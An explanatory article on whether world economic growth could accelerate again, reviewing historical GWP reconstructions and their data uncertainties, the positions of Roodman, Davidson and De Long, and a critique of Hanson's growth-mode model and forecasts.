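# Could the long-run future be radically unlike the past? Historical changes in economic growth and the case for another

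## What does it mean to say that the future could be radically unlike the past?

World economic growth is the yearly increase in the goods and services that humanity produces. For most of the last ten thousand years, it was too slow for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Today the world economy doubles in roughly a generation. Some economists and philosophers infer from this history that growth could speed up again, in which case a coming century might differ from ours much more than the twentieth differed from the nineteenth. Many other economists expect growth to remain steady because it has been steady in the richest countries since about 1870.

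The economist Robin Hanson set out a version of the bolder view that later writers still argue with in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He divided the past into hunting, farming and industry, which he called "modes". These are growth regimes, long periods that each have a characteristic growth rate. By his estimate, each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before, which he thought "weakly suggests" that a new one could appear within a century. David Roodman and Tom Davidson later took up the question at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how large the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) might be.

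### Growth rates and doublings

Economists measure the world's output as gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services produced in a year, adjusted for inflation. They count only the value that each producer adds, so that a baker's flour is not counted twice. Because prices differ between countries, statisticians convert every currency into "international dollars", which buy the same amount everywhere. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* (2026) gives GWP in these units for the years 1 to 2025.

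GWP equals the number of people times average output per person, so it can grow because there are more people, because each produces more, or both. Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence, and GWP grew mostly because the population did.

The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. If the rate stays constant, growth is exponential. After t years at rate g, output is (1 + g)^t times its starting level, and every doubling takes equally long. For low rates, the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the percentage rate, so output growing at 2% a year doubles every 35 years. The everyday use of "exponential" often to mean "faster and faster" is misleading here, because the percentage rate does not rise. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) gives the example of a virus whose carriers double every week. The number of carriers soars, but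 the growth rate stays at 100% a week. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate rises, so that each doubling tends to take less time than the last.

World output has grown superexponentially over the long run. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, assembled a series that runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people at $400 each, in 1990 dollars) to $73.6 trillion in 2019, or about fifteen and a half doublings. The first doubling took about 6,000 years and the most recent took 19. Nearly nine of the doublings took place in the 11,800 years up to 1820, and the rest in the two centuries since. The ancient figures are rough reconstructions that rely heavily on population estimates, but even a twofold error in the starting value would change the count by only one doubling.

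Davidson (2021) reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that annual GWP growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took more than six thousand years, and the next took about five hundred.

These dates are less certain than they look. In Roodman's published table, growth already averages 0.31% a year over the eleventh century, then falls again, and no interval averages above 3% until after 1950. On those dates, the first tenfold rise took about 6,000 years and the second about 950. The second was still much faster, but by a smaller margin than in Davidson's version.

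### What a century of growth amounts to

Differences between growth rates that look small in a single year become very large over a hundred.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Output after a century (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | about 2,300 years | 1.03 |
| 0.3% | about 230 years | 1.35 |
| 3% | about 23 years | 19 |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | about 250 billion |

Someone who lived to a hundred would see the world economy grow by about a third at 0.3% a year, or to nineteen times its original size at 3%.

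Gross world product (GWP) multiplied by roughly 3 in the nineteenth century and 17 in the twentieth. Roodman's table has no entry for 1800 or 1900, so these figures are interpolated from its neighbouring dates, between which output multiplied by 3.7 (1820 to 1913) and by 19 (1913 to 2010). Output grew by a larger factor in the 97 years after 1913 than it did from 1 CE to 1870, when it grew about fourteenfold.

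Part of this came from population growth, but average income rose too. *Global income is rising*, from Human Progress, gives income per person as $1,140 a year in 1800, $2,180 in 1900 and $13,172 in 2008, using figures from Angus Maddison, the economic historian whose estimates underlie most such series. Average income nearly doubled in the nineteenth century, then rose sixfold by 2008.

If growth held at 3% a year throughout the twenty-first century, output would multiply by 19, close to the seventeenfold expansion of the twentieth century. By this measure the century would resemble the last one, even if its products were unfamiliar. Davidson uses the term "explosive growth" only for growth in gross world product (GWP) above 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. At 30% a year, the economy would grow seventeenfold in eleven years.

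The figure of 250 billion in the table is best read as a reason to doubt that such a rate could last for a hundred years. But even twenty years of it would multiply output by 190, which is more than the growth of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries combined. A growth factor is still a crude measure of difference, because it doesn't show what people would produce or who would own it.

### A steady trend and an accelerating one

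Forecasters of long-run growth usually begin with frontier economies, the countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes. These countries cannot grow quickly by adopting methods already used elsewhere, as Japan did while it was catching up, so their growth records are the best available guide to how fast new technology raises income.

The standard example is the United States, where income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. A chart in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) shows income leaving this path during the Great Depression and the Second World War, then returning to it. Roodman, who starts in 1820, estimates 1.7% a year.

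Population growth is slowing, and poorer countries have less catching up to do as they approach the frontier, so the conventional forecast, according to Roodman, is for world growth of 2.5% a year or less. At 2.5%, output would grow about 12-fold in a century, which is rather less than it grew in the twentieth century.

Extending the ten-thousand-year record in the same mechanical way gives a very different result. If the growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and only centuries to rise from 0.3% to 3%, a naive extrapolation predicts that it will reach 30% within decades.

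The two records are compatible as history, because growth can speed up for millennia and then hold steady for 150 years, which is roughly what happened. They conflict only when someone extrapolates them into the future. Income per person at the frontier also accelerated and then stopped accelerating, so the conflict doesn't come merely from comparing income per person in one country with total world output. In Roodman's figures for France, which he uses as a stand-in for the frontier, income per person rose by a factor of 1.8 between 1 CE and 1820 and by a factor of 21 between 1820 and 2019.

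Before bringing in any theory, Davidson gives some weight to both trends. He favours the steady trend for the near future, because its data are newer and better, and shifts weight towards the accelerating trend as the horizon lengthens. That seems a sensible starting point, but it is a judgement, and a reader who trusts the ancient data less will shift towards the accelerating trend more slowly.

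Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) dispute even the steady trend. In *Is Growth Additive?*, they find that total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital and the usual measure of technology, rises by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. An economy that adds one unit of output a year grows by 2% when its output is 50 units but by only 1% when its output is 100. If the finding is right, extending a constant percentage rate overstates future productivity growth even if the trend never breaks.

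### Precedent, mechanism and limits

Three arguments support the idea that the future may not resemble the recent past. Readers often treat them as one, but evidence against one argument may not weaken the others.

The argument from precedent is that growth has accelerated before. Roodman counts at least two marked accelerations in ten thousand years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and says that hardly anyone foresaw either. An observer in 1700 with his table would have found no century in which world output grew faster than 0.4% a year. Growth of 3% would have been far outside all experience, much as 30% is now.

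Davidson thinks it would be strange to rule out another increase on the basis of 120 years of steady growth, without a deeper understanding of what drives growth. Precedent alone doesn't support much more than that. Two cases are a small sample, and we can't use them to estimate when a third would happen unless we also assume a pattern in their spacing, as Hanson does.

The argument from mechanism starts with what caused growth to accelerate in the past. On the account Davidson favours, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. This loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer societies began to have fewer children. Growth might accelerate again if something could take the place of the missing people, and Davidson examines whether AI could do so.

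This argument claims more than precedent does, because it specifies a condition under which growth would speed up and offers an explanation for why growth stopped accelerating. That also makes it easier to refute. An economist could reject it by showing that population never drove innovation in this way, or that AI systems could not fill the gap. Interest in the argument extends beyond Open Philanthropy. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the growth economist Charles Jones grants that American growth has been stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years but still finds it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence would raise the rate.

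The argument from limits does not depend on growth having accelerated in the past. Karnofsky, a colleague of Roodman and Davidson, points out in *This Can't Go On* that the world cannot sustain growth of a few percent a year for very long on a historical scale. At 2% a year, output multiplies by about 3 × 10^70 in 8,200 years. Our galaxy contains about 10^70 atoms, so an economy of that size would need to produce several times today's world output per atom. Magnus Vinding's *The future of growth* quotes a similar calculation by Hanson, in which an economy that doubled every fifteen years would grow by a factor of 10^200 in ten thousand years.

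An obvious objection is that creativity could perhaps raise the quality of life indefinitely with a fixed stock of material, since a better song or medicine may need no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky considers this objection in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* and keeps his conclusion. The objection does show that we can't derive a limit on value from the number of atoms alone. But relying on it requires the strong assumption that people could keep finding the same material 2% more valuable every year for thousands of years.

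The limits argument, if it succeeds, shows only that the present growth rate must end by a deadline thousands of years away. It does not show whether growth will rise or fall before then, and *This Can't Go On* allows for both stagnation and explosion. The argument also counts against any lasting explosion, because at 30% a year the economy would reach the same impossible multiple in about six hundred years. But proving that growth must eventually stop does not prove that it cannot first speed up. The arithmetic of limits is also separate from the case from precedent, so discrediting the output figures for 5000 BCE would weaken only the latter.

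### Stagnation and collapse

The future could be radically unlike the past without faster economic growth. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts possible futures into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau, and "posthumanity", by which he means a condition far beyond present human capacities. Only posthumanity resembles an economic explosion.

A plateau would differ sharply from the last two centuries. If growth fell back to 0.3% a year, output would rise by about a third in a century, as slowly as in the late Middle Ages, but average income would start at about twenty times subsistence level. Davidson considers stagnating growth highly plausible, partly because slower population growth would add fewer researchers.

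World output can also shrink. In Roodman's table it falls by about 4% over the fourteenth century, the century of the Black Death, and it probably fell further before partly recovering by the century's end. A decline of 3% a year for a century would leave less than a twentieth of the original economy. Roodman thinks a very large negative shock would most likely be human-made, and he lists climate change, nuclear winter and a bioengineered pandemic as possible sources.

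He thinks a system that grows faster as it gets larger is unstable, and that this instability could lead to either acceleration or collapse. Collapse could occur, for instance, if rapid expansion used up a natural resource on which the system depended. He expects some mixture of the two.

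## How do we know how fast economies grew before 1800?

Nobody measured world output before 1800, so economists must reconstruct it. For late medieval and early modern Europe, they can work from records of wages and prices. For 5000 BCE, they have no written records, so they multiply an estimate of the population by an assumption about how much each person produced.

### Population times an assumed income

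Roodman takes his population figure for 5000 BCE, 5 million people, from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). For average income, he assumes $400 a year in 10,000 BCE and earlier, which is Maddison's estimate of subsistence, and uses Maddison's figure of $467 for 1 CE. Between those dates, he assumes that income rises with population on a logarithmic scale, by about 0.04% for every 1% increase in population. This gives an average income of $404 in 5000 BCE, which multiplied by 5 million people gives a GWP of $2.02 billion.

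Early GWP estimates therefore mostly track population. Between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, Roodman's GWP grows by a factor of 49, population by a factor of 42, and income per person by a factor of only 1.17. Any acceleration in this part of the series therefore comes from the population estimates.

The usual argument for assuming nearly constant income per person is that early economies were Malthusian, meaning that extra output led to more people and income per person stayed near subsistence. This is reasonable for the average over millennia but helps little with particular centuries. Maddison gives world incomes for 1, 1000 and 1500 CE, and Roodman uses population to estimate income between those dates, as he does for earlier ones. Because Maddison's income figure rises steeply between 1000 and 1500, Roodman's estimates for those centuries add 0.64% to income for every 1% increase in population,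 about fifteen times as much as before 1 CE.

Roodman's table gives a growth rate of 0.31% a year for the eleventh century. About 0.19 percentage points of that come from the population estimates. The other 0.12 come from the rule for filling gaps, because the table has no separate estimate of income in 1100. The same rule makes average income fall from $551 to $541 over the fourteenth century, although, as Roodman notes, historians think average income in Europe rose after the Black Death.

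Our World in Data last updated its GWP figures in July 2026, but its historical sources are older. They are Maddison's own database from 2010 and the 2023 release of the Maddison Project, the research group that continues his work.

### Where the population figures come from

Researchers estimate populations before farming by multiplying the area people inhabited by an assumed density. Roodman uses Edward Deevey's 1960 figures for dates before 10,000 BCE. For 300,000 BCE, Deevey assumed 0.012 people per square kilometre across 85 million square kilometres, which gives about 1 million people. These calculations are easy to get wrong. In 1984, Kenneth Weiss published an estimate of 0.5 million people for a period more than half a million years ago, but when Roodman multiplied Weiss's own area and density, he got 9.65 million.

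For later dates, most series depend on McEvedy and Jones. The economist Timothy Guinnane examined their methods in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021) and concluded that their figures for most countries before 1500 are little more than guesses.

A good reconstruction of past population starts from a reliable census and works backwards, adding the people who died or left and subtracting those who were born or arrived. Historians have done this for England from the census of 1841 back to 1541. Few other places have the records for it. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones cite a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards, yet they give population figures back to 400 BCE. For about a third of all countries, they enter the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. They also used the kind of economy they thought a place had to estimate how many people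 it could feed, so their population figures are partly based on their opinions about the economy.

McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that they preferred their total for world population in 1 CE partly because it fitted better on the "exponentially rising curve" that, in their view, everyone agreed on. A researcher who fits a growth curve to these numbers may therefore recover some of the curve they assumed.

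Guinnane mainly criticizes research that compares individual countries. A world total could be more accurate than its parts if their errors are unrelated, because an overestimate for Poland may offset an underestimate for Burma. But if many of the country figures rely on the same assumption about steady growth, adding them up won't remove any error it causes.

Published population series rarely differ by more than 30%. The economist J. Bradford De Long compared several of them while building his own GWP series for *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.–Present* (1998). He found only one exception, which put the population around 5000 BCE at eight times the usual figure, but he warned that agreement didn't make the estimates correct. Authors had copied, adjusted and extended one another's numbers. McEvedy and Jones say that their world totals match earlier ones largely by construction,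 and Maddison used their work extensively for the years before 1500.

Scholars disagree much more about populations they have debated in detail. In the early twentieth century, estimates for North America north of Mexico City before European contact ran from 1.2 to 18 million. According to Guinnane, later work narrowed the range to 1.2 to 6.1 million, still a fivefold difference.

HYDE, a historical database that climate modellers use, gives rough error ranges for its population figures. These are ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for 1 CE, ±25% for 1700, ±5% for 1900 and ±1% from 2000 onwards. Its compilers don't say how likely each range is to contain the true value, and ±100%, taken literally, would include a population of zero. Roodman uses the ranges to give the oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones.

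Errors of this size affect some conclusions much more than others. The table below uses Roodman's figures for world population in 10,000 BCE (4 million) and 1700 (603 million), and varies only the figure for 1 CE, within HYDE's range.

| Population in 1 CE | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Growth per year, 1 CE to 1700 |
|---|---|---|
| 42 million (75% lower) | 0.024% | 0.16% |
| 168 million (Roodman's figure) | 0.037% | 0.075% |
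| 294 million (75% higher) | 0.043% | 0.042% |

The population growth rate after 1 CE doubles with the middle figure, rises nearly sevenfold with the lowest, and doesn't rise with the highest. The ends of the range are extreme, but even with a figure 30% above Roodman's, the growth rate would rise by only about half (from 0.040% to 0.060%) instead of doubling. The average over the whole period is the same in all three rows because it depends only on the population at the first and last dates.

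### Inferring income from population growth

De Long tried to improve on the assumption of a constant income. Maddison's estimates of world income then began in 1820, and De Long wanted to extend them backwards. He plotted world population growth against average income from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War and found a close fit. Each extra $1,165 of average income went with population growth one percentage point a year faster.

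A Malthusian can read this as cause and effect, since people with more than they need for subsistence have more surviving children. De Long then ran the relation in reverse, using population growth to infer income. His figures imply that population stands still at about $340 a year, so his method amounts to

income = $340 + $1,165 × (population growth in % per year).

Around 5000 BCE his smoothed growth rate is about 0.035% a year, which adds $41 to the $340 for an income of $381 per person. With 5 million people, GWP comes to $1.9 billion, close to Roodman's $2.02 billion. Both estimates use the same population and put income near subsistence, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

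De Long later defended the underlying logic in a commentary he added to the 2014 reprint of *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* on the website of Equitable Growth, a think tank. "Lacking data, we can make data up out of thin air," he wrote, by reasoning from slow population growth to poverty. Well-fed pre-industrial people roughly double their numbers every generation, or grow by about 2.5% a year, as European settlers did in the Americas. World population grew by only 0.07% a year from 5000 BCE to 1345, so most people must have had barely enough to live on. This is strong evidence that incomes were low, but much weaker evidence for whether they were $404 or $494.

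Roodman tested De Long's method on that finer question. Maddison's later estimates of average world income for the years 1, 1000 and 1500 are $467, $453 and $566, while De Long's method gives $404, $494 and $512. Over the first thousand years, income falls slightly in Maddison's series and rises by more than a fifth in De Long's. The mismatch shows that experts disagree about whether average income rose or fell over that millennium, but it doesn't prove De Long wrong, because Maddison's figures are rough too. The choice of incomes also affects the growth rate of GWP over the same period, which is about 0.065% a year with De Long's incomes and 0.043% in Roodman's table.

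Roodman's more basic objection is that De Long took a relationship from a period when the world was escaping the Malthusian trap and applied it to periods when the world was still in it. He also found that some of the data points behind the $1,165 are interpolations, and that De Long averaged population growth over neighbouring intervals without weighting them by length, so the 13 years from 1 to 14 CE count as much as the two centuries before them.

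De Long's other adjustment, for new kinds of goods, has a larger effect. Maddison values past output at recent prices, which takes no account of goods that didn't exist. De Long wrote that he would be extremely unhappy with his present income if he could buy nothing invented after 1800. He estimated that about three-quarters of current world spending goes on kinds of goods unavailable in 1800. In some growth models, real output is proportional to purchasing power times the number of different goods, so he multiplied growth in output per person since 1800 by four. He in effect called this "somewhat arbitrary", and also published a series without it.

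His preferred series includes the adjustment, which lowers estimated GWP in 5000 BCE from $1.9 billion to $0.51 billion and raises estimated growth between 1800 and 2000 from 2.1% to 2.8% a year.

Roodman leaves the adjustment out. He argues that goods also became better and more varied between 800 and 1800, and that nobody knows by how much. An adjustment that begins in 1800 makes the modern acceleration bigger simply because it starts then. But if new goods have appeared faster since 1800 than before, as seems likely, the standard figures, which leave them out, understate how much growth sped up.

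### Wages, skeletons and radiocarbon

Some evidence comes from sources other than the population tables. From 1280 onwards, Roodman's income series for France draws on Leonardo Ridolfi's study of wages and prices in original records, including those for work on Chartres Cathedral. In 2011 dollars, French income per person rose from $1,469 in 1300 to $1,853 in 1400, then hardly changed over the next four centuries, standing at $1,748 in 1700 and $1,867 in 1820. The rise between 1300 and 1400 fits Malthusian theory, since the plague left fewer people to share the same land.

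These figures support the assumption that incomes were nearly flat, at least for one country. Technology could still have improved, because better methods in a Malthusian economy may increase the population without raising income per person.

Skeletons give a rougher guide to living standards over a much longer period. De Long's commentary for Equitable Growth cites research on height by the economist Richard Steckel and others. Adult men averaged about 63 inches in the pre-industrial past, compared with about 69 inches both today and in the Mesolithic, just before farming. Height shows no consistent trend between the invention of agriculture and the industrial age.

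This evidence confirms that farmers were poor, but it fits badly with a series in which income rises slowly from $400 in 10,000 BCE. If height followed income closely, income would have fallen when people took up farming. But height also depends on disease, and the skeletons of early farmers show plenty of it, so we can't infer from height alone whether income fell.

Radiocarbon dating offers a way to estimate population growth without a census. Archaeologists use it to date charcoal, bone and other remains of living things. If larger populations leave more of these remains, the number of dated samples from each period should rise and fall with population.

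Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, applied this idea to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. They converted each radiocarbon measurement into a spread of possible calendar dates, added the spreads together and corrected the total for old material that had decayed. They then fitted a constant growth rate to the period from 13,000 to 6,000 years ago. They estimated that the population grew by 0.041% a year, plus or minus 0.003 percentage points, which means it doubled about every 1,700 years.

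Radiocarbon studies of Europe, where people were adopting farming, gave about the same long-run rate. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming brought no lasting acceleration in population growth. The anthropologist Robert Bettinger (2016) described the work as compelling in *Prehistoric hunter–gatherer population growth rates rival those of agriculturalists*.

They calculate that a population with death rates like those of modern hunter-gatherers needs 4.11 births per woman to grow by 0.04% a year, and that at 4.15 births it would grow twice as fast. For growth to stay this slow for thousands of years, birth and death rates must have stayed very close to each other, which suggests that something brought them back together whenever they diverged.

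Other archaeologists do find that populations grew faster after farming arrived. In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) compared radiocarbon dates with the share of young people among the skeletons in prehistoric cemeteries, which rises when women have more children. Both measures pointed to faster growth, and they were correlated. Zahid and colleagues reply that the cemetery evidence reveals birth rates but not death rates, and they allow for bursts of growth lasting a few centuries. The two findings are compatible if farming caused a surge in growth that rising deaths later cancelled.

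The method itself has drawn stronger criticism. In *A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation*, Heaton, Al-assam and Bard (2025) advise researchers to stop adding up dates in this way. The amount of radiocarbon in the atmosphere has varied, so converting measurements into calendar years can create false peaks and gaps. The standard procedure also converts each date separately, even though adding them up assumes that the samples share a common history. Heaton and his co-authors name the error estimates of Zahid and colleagues among those that are unreliable.

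False peaks that last a few centuries should have a limited effect on a growth rate measured over seven thousand years. A bias that increases steadily with age is more serious, because it changes the estimated rate directly. The formula that Zahid and colleagues use to correct for decayed material lowers their growth rate by about 0.012 percentage points a year, four times the error they state. They report that their conclusions don't depend on the correction, but a modest mistake in it would still change the growth rate by more than the stated error.

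Heaton and colleagues also point out that archaeologists often prefer to date the oldest or youngest sample from a site, which can make activity seem to rise whenever a culture begins or ends. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* cites work by Freeman and colleagues suggesting that the number of dates reflects energy use and that population rises less than proportionally, so a doubling of dates would mean less than a doubling of people.

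Despite these problems, the radiocarbon record is good evidence that prehistoric growth was a few hundredths of a percent a year, but it is not precise enough to show whether farming populations grew faster than foraging ones.

### What the uncertainty leaves standing

We don't need accurate ancient figures to know that economic growth has sped up greatly. If GWP had grown by an average of 0.2% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1700, Roodman's estimate of $397 billion for 1700 would imply that the whole world produced about $28 in 10,000 BCE, less than a tenth of what one person needs to survive. Even if output in 1700 was ten times his estimate, the same growth rate would imply too little output in 10,000 BCE to keep one person alive. Average growth before 1700 must therefore have been below 0.2% a year. Since then it has been about 1.65%, and a 25% error in the figure for 1700 would change that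 by less than 0.1 percentage points.

We have no similar argument to establish how growth changed between 10,000 BCE and 1500. Population may have grown by a steady 0.04% a year up to 1 CE, as Zahid and colleagues infer. Or its growth may have accelerated, from about a tenth of that rate before 5000 BCE to nearly twice that rate afterwards, as McEvedy and Jones's figures imply. Starting from 4 million people, the first path leads to about 220 million in 1 CE and the second to 168 million, a difference well within HYDE's range.

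## Did growth speed up in a few large steps?

One reading of this uncertain record is that growth stayed steady for very long periods and changed pace only a few times. Hanson expressed this as a formula and fitted it to two million years of output. Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, credits him as the first to study output, not just population, over so long a period.

Hanson wrote the first version of his paper in 1998 and kept revising it. Hanson's version of 3 May 2000 contains the full tables.

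### From a plain sum to a flexible one

His data come mostly from De Long's preferred series, which includes the fourfold adjustment for new kinds of goods. Before 10,000 BCE, he substituted two newer population figures: about 10,000 people in 2,000,000 BCE, as suggested by genetic evidence, and Weiss's estimate of half a million in 750,000 BCE.

In the simplest version of the model, output is the sum of several parts, each growing at its own constant rate. Suppose a new part of the economy is a thousandth the size of the old one and doubles every 15 years, while the old one hardly grows. After a century, the new part is only a tenth the size of the old. Fifty years later the two are equal, and soon the whole economy is growing almost as fast as the new part. Steady growth in one part can therefore go almost unnoticed for generations and then seem to start suddenly.

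Hanson needed four parts to fit the data well, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Three of them correspond to foraging, farming and industry. The 58-year part, which is the largest from 1730 to 1903, doesn't correspond to any obvious kind of economy. Hanson thought the fit needed it only because a plain sum of three parts changes pace too abruptly to match the Industrial Revolution.

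He therefore replaced the plain sum with a formula that economists use for combining inputs, called constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old part of the economy, y is the new part, and the power a sets how sharp the transition is. When a = 1, the formula is the plain sum. When a is very large, C is close to whichever part is larger, so the economy switches almost at once. When a is close to 0, the transition is very slow. Hanson combined foraging with farming using one value of a, then combined the result with industry using another.

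The growth rate of C is an average of the growth rates of x and y, weighted by x^a and y^a. If the new part is a tenth the size of the old, its weight is 9% when a = 1. Hanson's fit produced two values of a, 2.4 and 0.094, which give the new part weights of 0.4% and 45%.

| Regime | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of output | Transition power (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 8.9 | not estimated |
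| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | over 9.2 | 0.094 |

The doublings of output measure how far each regime raised output above what the earlier regimes alone would have produced. Farming's 7.6 doublings, for example, amount to a roughly 190-fold increase. Farming grew about 246 times as fast as foraging, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming.

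The foraging row is the weakest. Its growth rate depends heavily on Weiss's estimate of half a million people, but Roodman got 9.65 million from Weiss's own figures for area and density. If that many people had been alive in 750,000 BCE, the population would have fallen by more than half before farming began. The radiocarbon study by Zahid and colleagues also found that foragers in Wyoming and Colorado doubled about every 1,700 years, roughly 130 times as fast as Hanson estimated for foragers. This suggests that foraging had no single characteristic growth rate, though a few thousand years of fast growth in one region could be consistent with a very low average over two million years if population often crashed.

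### Why farming replaced foraging and industry did not replace farming

With a = 2.4, farming's weight in the growth rate rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, or fewer than three of farming's doubling times. Industry's weight takes about 430 years to make the same rise, or about 68 of industry's doubling times. The industrial transition therefore takes fewer years but is far more gradual relative to the new regime's doubling time.

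Hanson explains the difference by how each new way of life affected the old one. Farmers and foragers competed for the same land and labour, so farming was a substitute for foraging. Industry and farming, by contrast, helped each other, because better farming freed workers for industry and improvements in industrial technology often spread to farms.

This explanation is plausible, but it matches the fitted dates poorly. In the table, industry overtakes the older economy only in 2020, long after farming had become a small part of world output. The programmer Hal Finney at first thought the date (2019 in the draft he saw) was a typo. Hanson (2000) replied to his comments in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*

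Hanson accepts that the date makes sense only if much of the non-farming economy counts as "old". The formula also makes the two parts hard to match to anything statisticians could measure, because with a = 0.094, total output in 2020 is about 1,600 times as large as either part.

He suggests, "though only weakly", that the new part might be the spread of knowledge through networks of specialists, as in science, whereas the old part was the spread of seeds and tools from place to place. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, and the number of American engineers every 10, which is close to the doubling times in his two models. But he chose from many measures of science, some of which grew faster and some slower, so a rough match isn't surprising.

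### How Hanson reaches a doubling time of two weeks

To forecast the next growth regime, Hanson assumes that the speed-up at each transition comes from one fixed probability distribution, and that the number of times the economy doubles before a transition comes from another. He can then use past transitions to estimate what the next one might be like.

Two transitions are very few, so he adds a regime from before human economies existed. The largest animals doubled in mass about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million. Together these rates imply that the largest animal brain doubled about every 34 million years, or roughly 16 times since animals became common in the fossil record. Foragers doubled every 224,000 years, about 152 times as fast.

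The three speed-ups are by factors of about 152, 246 and 144. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each factor gives Hanson's forecasts that the next regime will have a doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks.

The date is much less certain. If industry raised output by as many doublings as foraging or farming did, the next transition should have come in 1996 or 1976. The brain figure gives 2072. Hanson then counts each regime's own doublings during the period when it is dominant instead. Because industry becomes dominant only in 2020, this moves the dates to 2067 and 2075, or 2120 with the brain figure. "Within the next century" is a fair summary of these later dates, but he had no independent reason to prefer this method.

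In his example of such a transition, a regime with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks becomes noticeable in 2041, and the economy grows by a larger factor in the following six years than it had from two million BCE to 2040. One possible cause he mentions is computers that replace most human labour. Even a "slow" new regime, in which the economy doubled every two years, would be over in forty years if it lasted for twenty doublings. He expects growth to reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

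Hanson's forecast became bolder as he revised his paper. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, the email announcing the first version, Hanson (1998) expected a new regime within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In March 2000, he announced a revision in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* and wrote that he was basically predicting a "singularity", a futurist's term for runaway technological change. By December 2000, he put the next regime's doubling time in "days, not years".

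Most of this change comes from the choice of formula. Even in the May 2000 version, the plain sum gives possible doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years, much like the 1998 range. The longer times come from the small speed-ups on either side of the unexplained 58-year part. The CES formula removes that part, so it no longer gives the longer times.

### Two tests of the formula

Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data up to 1900 and using them to predict how much output would grow by 2000. The plain sum predicted a 35-fold rise, close to the 37-fold rise in his data. The CES formula, which he prefers, predicted only a 22-fold rise. Its estimate of industry's doubling time hardly changed (6.4 years, compared with 6.3 from the full data), but it predicted that industry would overtake the older economy around 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that the model estimates growth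 rates more reliably than dates.

The plain sum's success is less impressive than it looks. Hanson had already seen the twentieth century when he decided how many parts to include, and a forecaster in 1900 might well have chosen three. De Long published his series in 1998, so his figure for 2000 was a projection. His adjustment for new goods accounts for about half of the 37-fold rise; without it, output rose 19-fold.

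Growth since 2000 provides a test that Hanson could not have influenced. The CES formula predicts that growth in 2020 would be halfway between farming's 0.08% a year and industry's 11%, or about 5.5%. It also predicts that output would multiply by 2.7 between 2000 and 2019.

According to Roodman, output doubled, growing by about 3.7% a year. The comparison is slightly unfair to Hanson, because his data include De Long's adjustment and Roodman's do not. The adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth. If it kept adding that much after 2000, output grew by about 4.4% a year and multiplied by 2.3, which is still below the forecast.

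| Growth in output | 1900 to 2000 (models fitted to data up to 1900) | 2000 to 2019 (models fitted to data up to 2000) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the plain sum | 35-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Predicted by the CES formula | 22-fold | 2.7-fold |
| Actual, with the adjustment for new goods | 37-fold | 2.3-fold |
| Actual, without it | 19-fold | 2.0-fold |

The plain sum comes closer to the adjusted figures in both periods. The CES formula predicts too little growth in the twentieth century and too much afterwards.

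The CES formula gets the direction of change wrong, which is a bigger problem than the size of its error. It implies that growth rose from about 4.0% a year in the mid-1960s to 4.8% in the mid-1990s, but in De Long's adjusted series growth fell from about 5.7% a year in the 1960s to about 4% in the 1990s. *Historical economic growth trends*, an analysis by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, likewise finds that growth stopped accelerating and slowed over the last half-century.

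Two or three decades of slow growth count against the claim that the world is still partway through a transition to 11% growth, though they can't refute a model that covers two million years. Hanson's two-week forecast starts from that 11% rate, yet the world economy never grows much faster than half that rate in De Long's series.

### How much can so few transitions show?

Hanson called his forecast of the next doubling time "remarkably precise" because his three values lie within about a week of one another. But three similar numbers can easily come from a distribution with a wide spread. If the logarithms of the speed-ups follow a bell curve, the standard 95% range for the next doubling time runs from about three days to eight weeks. Without the brain figure, only two cases remain, and the range runs from under an hour to about twelve years, which includes the possibility that growth doesn't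 accelerate at all.

The apparent precision therefore depends on treating the growth of animal brains as the same kind of event as the growth of economies. Hanson admits that brain size "does not translate very directly into world product". He includes it because a human economy could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a large brain, so brain growth was the relevant process before foraging. That is a reason to think brains mattered, but a weak reason to expect the step from brains to foraging to resemble the step from industry to whatever follows.

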